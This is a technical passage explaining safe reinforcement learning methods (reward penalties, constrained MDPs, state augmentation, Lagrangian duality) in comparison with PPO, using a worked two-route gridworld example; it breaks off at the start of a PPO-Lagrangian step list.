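# Safe reinforcement learning methods compared with PPO: constraints, shields and reward penalties

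## PPO and the meaning of safety in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for this training. Engineers use it for robots and games, and use variants of it to train language models. PPO does not account for harm separately from the reward, so if the designer forgets to include an accident in the reward, the algorithm does not correct the omission.

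Safe reinforcement learning tries to add the protection that plain PPO lacks by subtracting penalties from the reward, setting limits on harm, or blocking dangerous actions. Some of the evidence that these additions work comes from small grid worlds, where agents trained with them have fewer accidents than agents trained with plain PPO. It is much less clear how much these results show about walking robots or language models, partly because "safe" covers several quite different conditions.

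### An agent on a grid

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains the basic terms with a rabbit in a four-cell gridworld, an environment in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The rabbit's cell is the state, and its possible moves are the actions. The rabbit moves east for no reward, north to a carrot worth +10, then west into a hazard worth −100. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes those probabilities, and in anything larger than a toy problem, a neural network computes them.

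The return is the total reward of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish, usually with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 does the discounting:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the rabbit's three moves give 0 + 9 − 81 = −72, compared with −90 without discounting. Discounting shrinks the hazard's penalty more than the carrot's reward because the hazard comes later. The effect is considerable over long episodes, since even with γ = 0.99, an accident a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

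PPO also uses the value of a state and the advantage of an action. The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards under the current policy. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking that action minus the value of the state, so a positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy usually does there.

The reward in Santana's grid includes a penalty of 100 for the hazard, so PPO would learn to keep the rabbit away. "Unconstrained PPO", by contrast, means PPO trained on the task reward alone, with no added safety mechanism. The distinction matters when reading results because some studies give their PPO baseline a reward that already penalizes harm. Outperforming that baseline is a different finding from outperforming an agent with no information about harm.

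### How PPO changes a policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to solve a practical problem. Experience is expensive, so one would like to learn several times from the same batch of it, but doing so with the older methods often produced "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm repeats a loop:

1. The current policy, now called the old policy, runs in the environment for a fixed number of steps, often in many parallel copies. The program records every state, action and reward.
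2. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. From this the program estimates the advantage A of each recorded action. The simplest estimate is R + γV(next state) − V(present state). PPO usually blends it with estimates that look further ahead, since the one-step version carries over the critic's errors and the longer ones pick up more of the luck of a single run.
3. For each recorded action the program forms the probability ratio r, the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. At the start of the update the two policies are the same and r = 1.
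4. The program adjusts the new policy to maximise the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), making several passes over the batch in small shuffled pieces. The new policy then becomes the old policy, and the loop begins again with fresh experience.

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise sets it to the nearer of those two values. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

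If an action has advantage A = 2 and its probability has risen by 30%, then r = 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there however much further r rises, so this term no longer pushes the action's probability up in this round. The other combinations of A and r are less symmetric than one might expect. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) works through all of them, and with the same numbers they come out as follows.

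| r | A | rA | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Full push to lower the probability |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Full push to raise the probability |

PPO's clip stops the update only where the policy has already moved far in the direction that improves the objective. It does not reduce the correction where the policy has moved the wrong way.

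PPO's clipping protects the learning process. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

### Why clipping is not a safety device

Santana's textbook describes clipping as a source of "controlled, safe updates". This is fair if "safe" means that the learning curve will not collapse, but clipping does not address whether the agent hurts anybody. The objective uses action probabilities and advantages, and the advantages come from the reward. A dangerous action with a positive advantage therefore still becomes more likely, only in smaller steps. If each round stopped exactly at the clip boundary, an action that started with a probability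 of 1% would become a fifth more likely each time and pass 95% after 25 rounds. A training run commonly has hundreds of rounds.

The clip also limits how fast the probability of a bad action can fall. In the second row of the table, that probability is already falling, and the clip prevents it from falling faster in that round. Colletti and Holzinger prove that the clipped objective produces the same gradient as a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the old one, with a weight that is zero except where the clip takes effect. Clipping therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one even when the old one is unsafe. For example, if the old policy makes an agent walk along the edge of a cliff, clipping keeps the agent close to the edge under the next policy.

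PPO's clip only loosely limits how much an update changes the policy. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that probability ratios often leave the permitted interval and cites values as high as 40 in some tasks. Once the clip removes an action's contribution to the gradient, updates from other actions in the batch can still move its ratio through the shared network, and nothing pulls it back. A ratio inside the interval can also hide a large change in behaviour. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a probability falling from 0.99 to 0.80, which produces a ratio of about 0.81, still inside the interval. If that action were "brake", the agent would go from failing to brake one time in a hundred to one time in five, without the clip taking effect on any of the recorded braking actions.

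Many implementations therefore add a second limit on policy change. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes the usual one, which ends the round of updates early when the new policy has drifted too far from the old. This restricts policy change more tightly, but it still measures the distance between policies and doesn't account for accidents.

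### Cost and the constrained problem

Describing harm requires a second signal, called cost, which is separate from the reward and counts harmful events. A violation is one occurrence of an event that the safety rule forbids. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

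Adding cost to the usual ingredients (states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another) gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The agent's problem is then

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_r its expected return, J_c its expected total cost, and d the cost limit, the highest expected cost allowed. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the policies that respect the limit the feasible set. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If no policy respects them all, the feasible set is empty and the problem has no solution.

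Ray and colleagues make a good case for separating cost from reward. A designer often knows how many accidents are tolerable and can set the limit d to that number, but nobody can work out before training what penalty per accident would produce it. They add that a cost may still apply when the task changes. The cost for striking a person is the same whichever product is being assembled, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use in learning to assemble another.

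They also report the main objection, that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Somebody must still write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an agent that satisfies its constraint and does harm anyway. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and they conjecture that separating things to do from things to avoid will make this easier. The first point is sound, but the objection still applies to any cost function that a person writes by hand.

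Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the cost limit. In *CRAX*, a newer benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. In tasks where each step in violation costs 1, a robot can break the rule for 24 steps per episode on average and still count as safe. This threshold is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but someone standing next to the robot would mean something much stricter by "safe".

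### What "safe" can mean

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) lists seven ways to formulate a safety constraint. Three meanings of safety are enough to judge most of the evidence.

The most popular definition of safety is low expected cost, the CMDP condition above. Because expected cost is an average, it does not show how accidents are distributed across episodes. An agent that has one accident in every episode has an expected cost of 1, and so does an agent that has a hundred accidents in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest.

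A limit on the probability of ever causing harm distinguishes these two agents, because the first is certain to have an accident in any given episode and the second has a 1% chance. The condition is P(the agent ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ, where δ is the permitted probability. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a legged robot, for which the unsafe states are those in which it has fallen over. Constraints of this kind are hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate them. One approximation limits the expected number of violations, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one violation. An agent whose expected number is at most 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of any violation. A policy can meet the 5% limit and still have an expected number above 0.05, so the approximation rules out some acceptable policies. If the first violation ends the episode,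 the probability and the expected number are equal.

A cost limit can be read as a probability only if the study does not discount its costs. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 50 counts as about 0.61 of a fall, so a limit of 0.05 on discounted cost would allow a policy that falls at that step in just over 8% of episodes.

In the strictest sense, safety means that the condition must hold at every step with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque limit of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can do permanent damage even if the average torque is low. Wachi and colleagues observe that such requirements usually lower the return, as one would expect, because they leave fewer policies to choose from.

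Each of the three can apply during training or only afterwards. An agent that falls a thousand times while learning and never again is safe only in the second sense. The difference is easy to overlook in a simulator, where accidents do no damage, but it matters when an agent learns on a physical machine. Wachi and colleagues tabulate which published algorithms come with a theoretical guarantee. They list eighteen for expected cost where the agent learns by acting. Twelve of these have no safety guarantee, five have one that holds after training has converged, and one has a guarantee that covers training too. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty weight on cost and the most common constrained baseline, is among the twelve. For the condition that must hold at every step with a fixed limit, seven of the eight algorithms have a guarantee that covers training. Those guarantees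 depend on assumptions about the environment, so the difficulty becomes making sure the assumptions hold.

Benchmarks also differ on whether to judge safety over the whole of training or by the final policy, and a method can do well on one measure but poorly on the other. Ray and colleagues recommend counting cost throughout training because they consider accidents during training to be real accidents. Tomilin and colleagues focus their main results on the final policy and report violations during training in an appendix.

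### Why PPO is the usual comparison

Safe methods often use PPO as their learner. Four of the seven safe algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues test have PPO in their names, and the baselines in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) combine a general learner, either PPO or one of two others, with a separate technique for handling cost. Comparing a PPO-based safe method with PPO isolates, or nearly isolates, the effect of the safety mechanism. If the safe method uses a different learner, a gap between it and PPO could come from the learner as easily as from the safety mechanism. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) includes one such method alongside five constrained baselines and unconstrained PPO.

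Unconstrained PPO also shows roughly how much return is available when safety is ignored. Ray and colleagues use it to check that an agent that does well at their tasks does not also avoid harm by accident. They then divide every other algorithm's scores by PPO's. These ratios can exceed 1, and TRPO, the older algorithm from which PPO descends, reached 1.09 on return. Neither algorithm receives information about harm, so committing fewer violations than PPO is a low bar for a safe method. It is more informative to measure how much return the method gives up to reduce violations and how it compares with other safe methods.

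PPO is also of interest because its clipped objective is the basis of GRPO, a method for training language models to reason, as Colletti and Holzinger note. Findings about clipping and harm on a grid therefore apply to those models too, as far as the algorithm goes.

The additions to PPO fall into three families. A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at each violation, which lowers the return that PPO maximises. A constrained method keeps cost separate from reward and looks for the highest-return policy whose expected cost stays under the limit. It usually does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises during training when cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. A shield is a component outside the learned policy that removes, replaces or reweights actions it judges unsafe.

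### A short route and a long route

A small invented example lets us compare the three families on the same numbers. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal, either by a short route beside a drop or by a longer route around the drop, which has one awkward corner.

| Route | Average return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.90 | 10% |
| Long | 0.70 | 1% |

The permitted chance of a fall is 5%. A fall ends the episode and counts as one violation, with an undiscounted cost of 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of a fall. The reward contains no penalty for falling, but the averages already include any reward the agent loses by not reaching the goal.

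Suppose an untrained policy picks each route half the time, for an average return of 0.80. The short route then has an advantage of +0.10 and the long route an advantage of −0.10, so PPO raises the probability of the short route until the agent almost always takes it. Average return rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but the chance of a fall also rises, from 5.5% to 10%, twice the permitted level. PPO has worked as designed, and clipping has only spread the change over more rounds.

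Taking the long route satisfies the 5% limit but reduces the return by 0.20. Under the strictest meaning of safety, the agent would have to stay where it is, because even the long route leads to a fall in one of every hundred episodes. The untrained policy falls in 5.5% of episodes, which is already over the limit. A method that has to respect the limit from the first episode therefore needs either a more cautious starting policy or some knowledge of the drop before the agent goes near it.

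## What theory says about penalties added to the reward

The simplest way to make PPO take account of the drop is to charge the agent for falling. The designer picks a weight w, replaces the reward r at each step with

r′ = r − w × (1 if the step is a violation, otherwise 0),

and runs PPO on r′ as usual. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula for its penalty baselines, with weights of 1 and 1,000. Such a wide spread gives an idea of how hard it is to know the right weight in advance.

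In the two-route example, the short route is now worth 0.90 − 0.10w and the long one 0.70 − 0.01w.

| w | Short route | Long route | PPO learns | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Short | 10% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Short | 10% |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.675 | Long | 1% |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.60 | Long | 1% |

The two are equal at a penalty weight of w = 0.20/0.09, or about 2.22. Below that weight the agent's fall rate is 10%, twice the 5% limit, and above it the rate is 1%, so no weight makes 5% the preferred outcome.

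### When a large enough penalty works

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an agent starts somewhere from which it can avoid failure for ever, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns the highest return that any failure-free policy can earn. Raising the penalty further does not lower the optimal return, because an agent that never fails never incurs it. The starting condition is needed because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a robot that has driven off a shelf has not hit the floor yet, but nothing it does will prevent that.

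The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness, that rewards are bounded, and that a doomed agent fails within some fixed number of steps T. Apart from a small one-step correction, a sufficient penalty is

(B − V) / γᵀ,

where B is the most reward a doomed agent can collect before it fails and V is the lowest value, under the best safe behaviour, of any state that is not yet doomed. The division by γᵀ makes up for discounting, which shrinks a penalty that arrives late. With γ = 0.9, a failure that takes 50 steps to arrive needs a penalty 194 times as large as an immediate one.

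For the shelf robot, the minimum penalty grows quickly with the length of the fall. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf but gains 1 per unit of time while falling. With the settings that Massiani and colleagues plot, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit and about 295 if it lasts five. They advise penalising the earlier event, which here means penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf rather than when it lands.

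The penalty needed also depends on how well the designer wrote the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right altitude at any speed, which also rewards a satellite speeding towards a crash, the penalty had to reach 111.

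In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) allow randomness and require the lowest achievable chance of ending in an unsafe state. The penalty they give as sufficient is the gap between the largest and smallest possible rewards, multiplied by D/C. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference that a choice between policies makes to the chance of ending safely. The threshold for the two routes has the same form, a gain in return (0.20) divided by a difference in risk (0.09). The penalty therefore has to be larger when the safer choice reduces risk by less. If the long route had a 9% chance of a fall instead of 1%, the threshold would rise from 2.22 to 20.

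They also state a converse, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task reward. That can't hold in general, since a reward that already favours the safe route needs no penalty, and in their four-state test a smaller penalty was sometimes enough. The useful result is that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe. Since D and C depend on every possible policy, their algorithm doesn't compute them, but sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values the critic has estimated so far.

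These results concern the optimal policy, which PPO only approximates. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. One difficulty is that the usual kind of network gives every action some probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices random. They prove that no finite penalty then gives exactly the safe solution, though a large enough one comes arbitrarily close. They also prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is safe, so an engineer can train the random policy and deploy only its most probable action. On a cliff gridworld, a larger bonus also led agents to walk further from the edge, where more of their possible moves were harmless, though they took longer to arrive.

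### When the rule permits some risk

When the limit is above zero, however, a fixed penalty weight can fail. Under the 5% limit, the best policy for the two routes chooses between them at random, taking the short one in 44% of episodes and the long one in 56%. It falls in exactly 5% of episodes and earns about 0.79. No fixed weight makes PPO learn this policy. Even at w = 2.22, the two routes earn the same reward after the penalty, so every mixture of them does too, and nothing in the reward steers PPO toward the mixture that meets the limit. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues find the same tie in an example with one risky action, and conclude that penalties alone are "ill-suited" to tasks that allow some risk.

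With w = 3, the agent falls in 1% of episodes and gives up only 0.09 of return. But in some problems no weight gives even an acceptable policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to base.

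The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base at every opportunity, so it spends half its time there and cannot spend a third of it at each site. If either weight is above 1, the agent moves to the site with the higher weight and stays. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including those that don't meet the requirements. The requirements in this example are minimums rather than limits on harm, but the mathematics is the same.

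The general reason is that an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, while the best policy under a constraint often has to randomise. Any weight that makes the randomising policy optimal therefore makes some non-random policy equally good, and maximising the reward doesn't favour one over the other. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continually adjusting the weights while the agent runs, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time.

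Another option is to penalize only the cost above the limit. If the penalty is ρ times the excess over 5%, any ρ above 2.22 makes the coin toss the unique best policy. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, generally match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, and that a finite weight is enough only for certain penalties with a sharp corner. In the two-route example, squaring the excess with ρ = 222 would still leave the agent falling in 5.5% of episodes. Neither version is an ordinary reward penalty, because the excess is a property of many episodes together and can't be subtracted from the reward at any single step.

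Fixed penalties remain popular because they don't require changes to the training code. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, but acknowledges that penalties are often a serviceable baseline and that solvers for constrained problems can oscillate or diverge. It objects to turning a requirement into a trade-off just because penalties are convenient.

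### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A plain penalty subtracts as much from the reward for the first violation as for the tenth. If the rule limits total cost per episode, the agent should behave differently when it is close to the limit, but it can't do so unless the state records the cost accumulated so far.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at the limit d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives its normal reward while the budget is at or above zero, and −n at every step once it is negative. This changes only the environment, so PPO can run on it unaltered. They prove that, with an infinite n, an optimal policy with a finite value stays within the budget with probability 1 and has the best return of all policies that do. In practice n must be finite, and they also prove that the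 optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows.

The condition about a finite value fails on the two routes if the budget is zero falls. An agent that takes either route cannot guarantee that it won't fall, so both routes would be worth minus infinity. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies the same construction to training one language model on another's reasoning, uses this condition to check the budget. If no candidate policy can stay within the budget, it is too small for any method.

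Sootla and colleagues trained PPO and two other learners to swing up a pendulum with a cost budget of 30, and evaluated five training runs on 100 episodes each. When the state included the budget, every episode stayed within the limit, while the constrained methods used for comparison exceeded it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues describe the result as safety with probability 1, but a policy that breaks the limit once in 1,000 episodes would also produce 500 episodes within it about 61% of the time. On a harder robot task, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

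In tests, removing the reward change made the agent behave like an unconstrained one. Removing the budget from the state made it too cautious on a double pendulum, where it left much of its allowance unused and did worse at the task. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back, probably because penalties that large outweigh the task costs, which lie between 0 and 1. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) keeps the budget in the state but replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which allows a proof about performance during learning.

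Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state and penalize it only in episodes that exceed the limit. They scale the penalty up over time to cancel the discounting. They prove that a large enough finite penalty weight keeps the expected cost under the limit, and that another finite weight keeps the probability of exceeding the limit under any chosen level.

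To apply the argument to the two routes, suppose staying put earns 0 and never leads to a fall. The best policy under a penalty w must do at least as well as staying put, so its return minus w times its chance of a fall is at least 0. No policy earns more than 0.90, so the chance of a fall is at most 0.90/w, and w = 18 guarantees the 5% limit. The true threshold was 2.22, so w = 18 is sufficient but much larger than necessary. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best of those that respect the limit.

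Jiang and colleagues tried several penalty weights on an 8 × 8 gridworld. Reaching the goal added 100 to the reward, each step subtracted 1, and one action in twenty was random. Each pit on the agent's path added between 1 and 1.5 to a cost with a limit of 2. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all gave high return within the limit, while a weight of 0.001 had much the same effect as no penalty. This tenfold range of good weights is encouraging, but the penalty was not the only safeguard, because the learner also avoided actions whose predicted cost would break the limit. They list the need to tune the weight for each environment as a limitation of the method.

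### Why a large penalty can stop exploration

In Massiani and colleagues' theorem, larger penalties never spoil the optimum. A very large penalty can still cause trouble during learning, because the agent starts with a poor policy.

Suppose a beginner falls in 40% of its attempts at the long route and earns 0.45 on average before the penalty, and does worse on the short one. With w = 2.5, an attempt at the long route is worth 0.45 − 2.5 × 0.40 = −0.55, while staying put is worth 0. PPO therefore teaches the agent to stay put, so the agent never gets the practice that would make the long route worth 0.675. No single weight solves this problem, because the beginner sets out only if w is below about 1.1, and the trained agent chooses the long route only if w is above 2.22.

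There are two obvious fixes. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* starts its penalised quadrotor from a policy that can already fly, to avoid poor early exploration. The other fix is to change the penalty weight during training, as Lagrange multiplier methods do. Jiang and colleagues' full algorithm starts with a high weight and cuts it by 5% whenever all recent episodes have stayed within the limit. This reduces excessive caution later in training but doesn't help an untrained policy at the start.

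In a lava gridworld where a quarter of the actions were random, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The workable range also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and recorded the largest that kept return above 75% of its unpenalised level. It was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated ant. Those agents adapt from their recent history without retraining, so the figures don't transfer to PPO, but the thirtyfold difference suggests that copying a weight from another environment is risky. Even within one environment, the weight depends on the units of cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), lowering the cost of a hole in a grid required a higher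 weight to get similar behaviour.

### Ending the episode as a penalty

Many environments end the episode when the agent falls or crashes. This acts as a penalty even if the designer never writes one, because the agent loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the agent can lose up to 100 in discounted reward. "Unconstrained PPO" is therefore still trained to avoid falls and crashes in these environments, and a safe method's advantage over it will depend partly on the size of this loss.

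If every step has a negative reward, an agent can do better by ending the episode early, even in an unsafe state. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state test, each step gave a reward of −1 and the unsafe state was nearer than the goal. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, the best policy went straight into it. The penalty had to exceed 2 before the best policy went to the goal.

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end the episode as soon as the agent breaks the constraint and give it a final reward r_e. They prove that in environments without randomness, a low enough r_e gives the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. Learning can also be faster, because the agent doesn't spend time learning what to do after a violation.

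Ending an episode when the agent does something unsafe again reduces exploration. Sun and colleagues placed a randomly moving agent in the middle of a map with strips of lava. The agent saw much less of the map when touching lava ended the episode than when it could keep moving. They regard this reduced exploration as the main obstacle for standard learners.

Ending the episode with a small penalty may also be too weak to prevent unsafe behaviour. Nangue Tasse and colleagues modified a Safety Gym task so that a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Agents trained with TRPO or either of two constrained methods still collided fairly often, because dashing towards the goal earned enough reward before a collision to make the risk worthwhile. Agents trained with TRPO and the learned penalty collided far less but earned a somewhat lower return.

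### What the method has to know

A reward penalty is attractive in practice because it needs no safety model. The designer needs a way to detect falls, but doesn't have to know where the drop is or how the agent moves. The detector has to be reliable, though, because if it misses half the falls, a penalty weight of 3 acts like a weight of 1.5, and the agent goes back to the short route.

With a penalty, the agent also learns about harm by causing it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most penalties act only after a violation, and adds to PPO an incentive to stay within the limit before that happens. Putting the budget into the state doesn't prevent violations during training, which Sootla and colleagues list among the problems their method leaves unsolved.

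With w = 2.5, the long route is better by only 0.025, and random variation in falls can hide so small a difference. By a rough calculation, an agent would need about 4,000 episodes on each route to detect it at two standard errors, and would fall about 440 times in total. With w = 10, the difference is 0.70, and about 80 episodes on each route would be enough, with about nine falls in total. The heavier penalty therefore avoids most of the accidents, provided that the agent is already competent enough to set out.

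## What theory says about constrained policy optimisation

In constrained methods, the designer sets the permitted fall rate instead of a penalty weight. If the environment is small and the designer knows all its rules, a computer can calculate the exact best policy within that limit. Learning algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian only approximate this policy, and on the two routes they can fail to find it even with perfect measurements.

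### Exact solutions by linear programming

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard solvers handle large ones quickly. A CMDP doesn't look like a linear program at first, because changing the action in one cell changes how often the agent visits every later cell. It becomes one if the variables are x(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Kushwaha and colleagues set out the program, which is, up to scaling,

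maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ)d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′),

with no x(s,a) below 0. Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The last line is bookkeeping: the time spent in a state must equal the time that begins there plus the time that flows in from other states. To read off the policy, divide each x(s,a) by the total for its state.

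An 8 × 8 grid with four moves gives a tiny problem with 256 variables, 64 flow-balance equations and one cost limit. But the solver needs every transition probability, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list.

In the two-route example, the only unknown is p, the probability of taking the short route. The return is 0.70 + 0.20p and the fall rate is 0.01 + 0.09p, so under the 5% limit p can be at most 0.04/0.09, or 44.4%. This value gives the mixture from the previous section, with a return of 0.789.

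The linear program also shows how much randomness a policy needs. It has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of variables above zero is at most the number of equations and limits combined. Each state the agent visits adds one equation and needs at least one variable above zero, so a single cost limit allows at most one extra variable. The agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, the agent needs to randomise in at most K states, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for discounted costs. Kushwaha and colleagues link randomising to problems with several constraints, but the choice between the two routes requires it with only one.

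A problem with an ordinary reward has a policy that is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example of a constrained problem with no such policy. The limit applies to the average over starting states, so harmless starts can offset dangerous ones. If half of all episodes began beyond the drop, with no chance of a fall, the agent could take the short route in the other half, at a 10% risk each time, and still meet the constraint because it would fall in only 5% of episodes overall.

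Randomising can also be hard to defend to a customer or an accident investigator, but ruling it out makes the problem much harder in general. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In the two-route example the check is trivial, and the best non-random policy is the long route, at 0.70. For a single limit on long-run average cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* avoids randomising by rotating between actions on a fixed schedule. Taking the short route four times and the long route five times in every nine episodes gives a fall rate of exactly 5%.

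### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

When the transition probabilities are unknown, most constrained methods start from the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, this is the return under a reward penalty of weight λ, plus the constant λd, so PPO can maximise it. Let g(λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves. A policy within the limit gains from the second term or breaks even, so g(λ) is never below the best return of the constrained problem. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this ceiling as low as possible.

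| λ | Short route: 0.90 − 0.05λ | Long route: 0.70 + 0.04λ | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.740 | 0.850 |
| 2.22 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The lowest upper bound on the return is 0.789, which equals the return from the linear program, so the duality gap (the difference between the two) is zero. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, the multiplier also measures how much the return would rise if the risk limit were loosened slightly. Near the 5% limit, each extra percentage point of permitted risk raises the return by about 0.022.

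Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no gap between the linear program and its dual under suitable conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the result for continuous states and actions. Their proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). The long route satisfies Slater's condition because its fall rate is 1% and the limit is 5%.

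This result is not obvious, because return is a complicated function of the policy and such problems often have a duality gap. The proof uses the same change of variables as the linear program. For any two policies and any chosen proportion, there is a third policy that divides its time between their patterns of behaviour in that proportion, and its return and costs are averages of theirs with the same weights. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

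The blending argument holds only if policies can randomise. If the agent had to commit to one route, the best permitted return would be 0.70 while the dual stayed at 0.789, a gap of 0.089. A gap can also appear when the constraint must hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with an uncertain transition probability, where the gap is positive and vanishes only when the probability's range shrinks to a single value.

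Even when the duality gap is zero, λ alone doesn't determine the policy, because the two routes still tie at λ = 2.22, as they did under a fixed penalty.

### PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

PPO-Lagrangian searches for the multiplier and the policy together. The version in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the program records rewards and costs separately.
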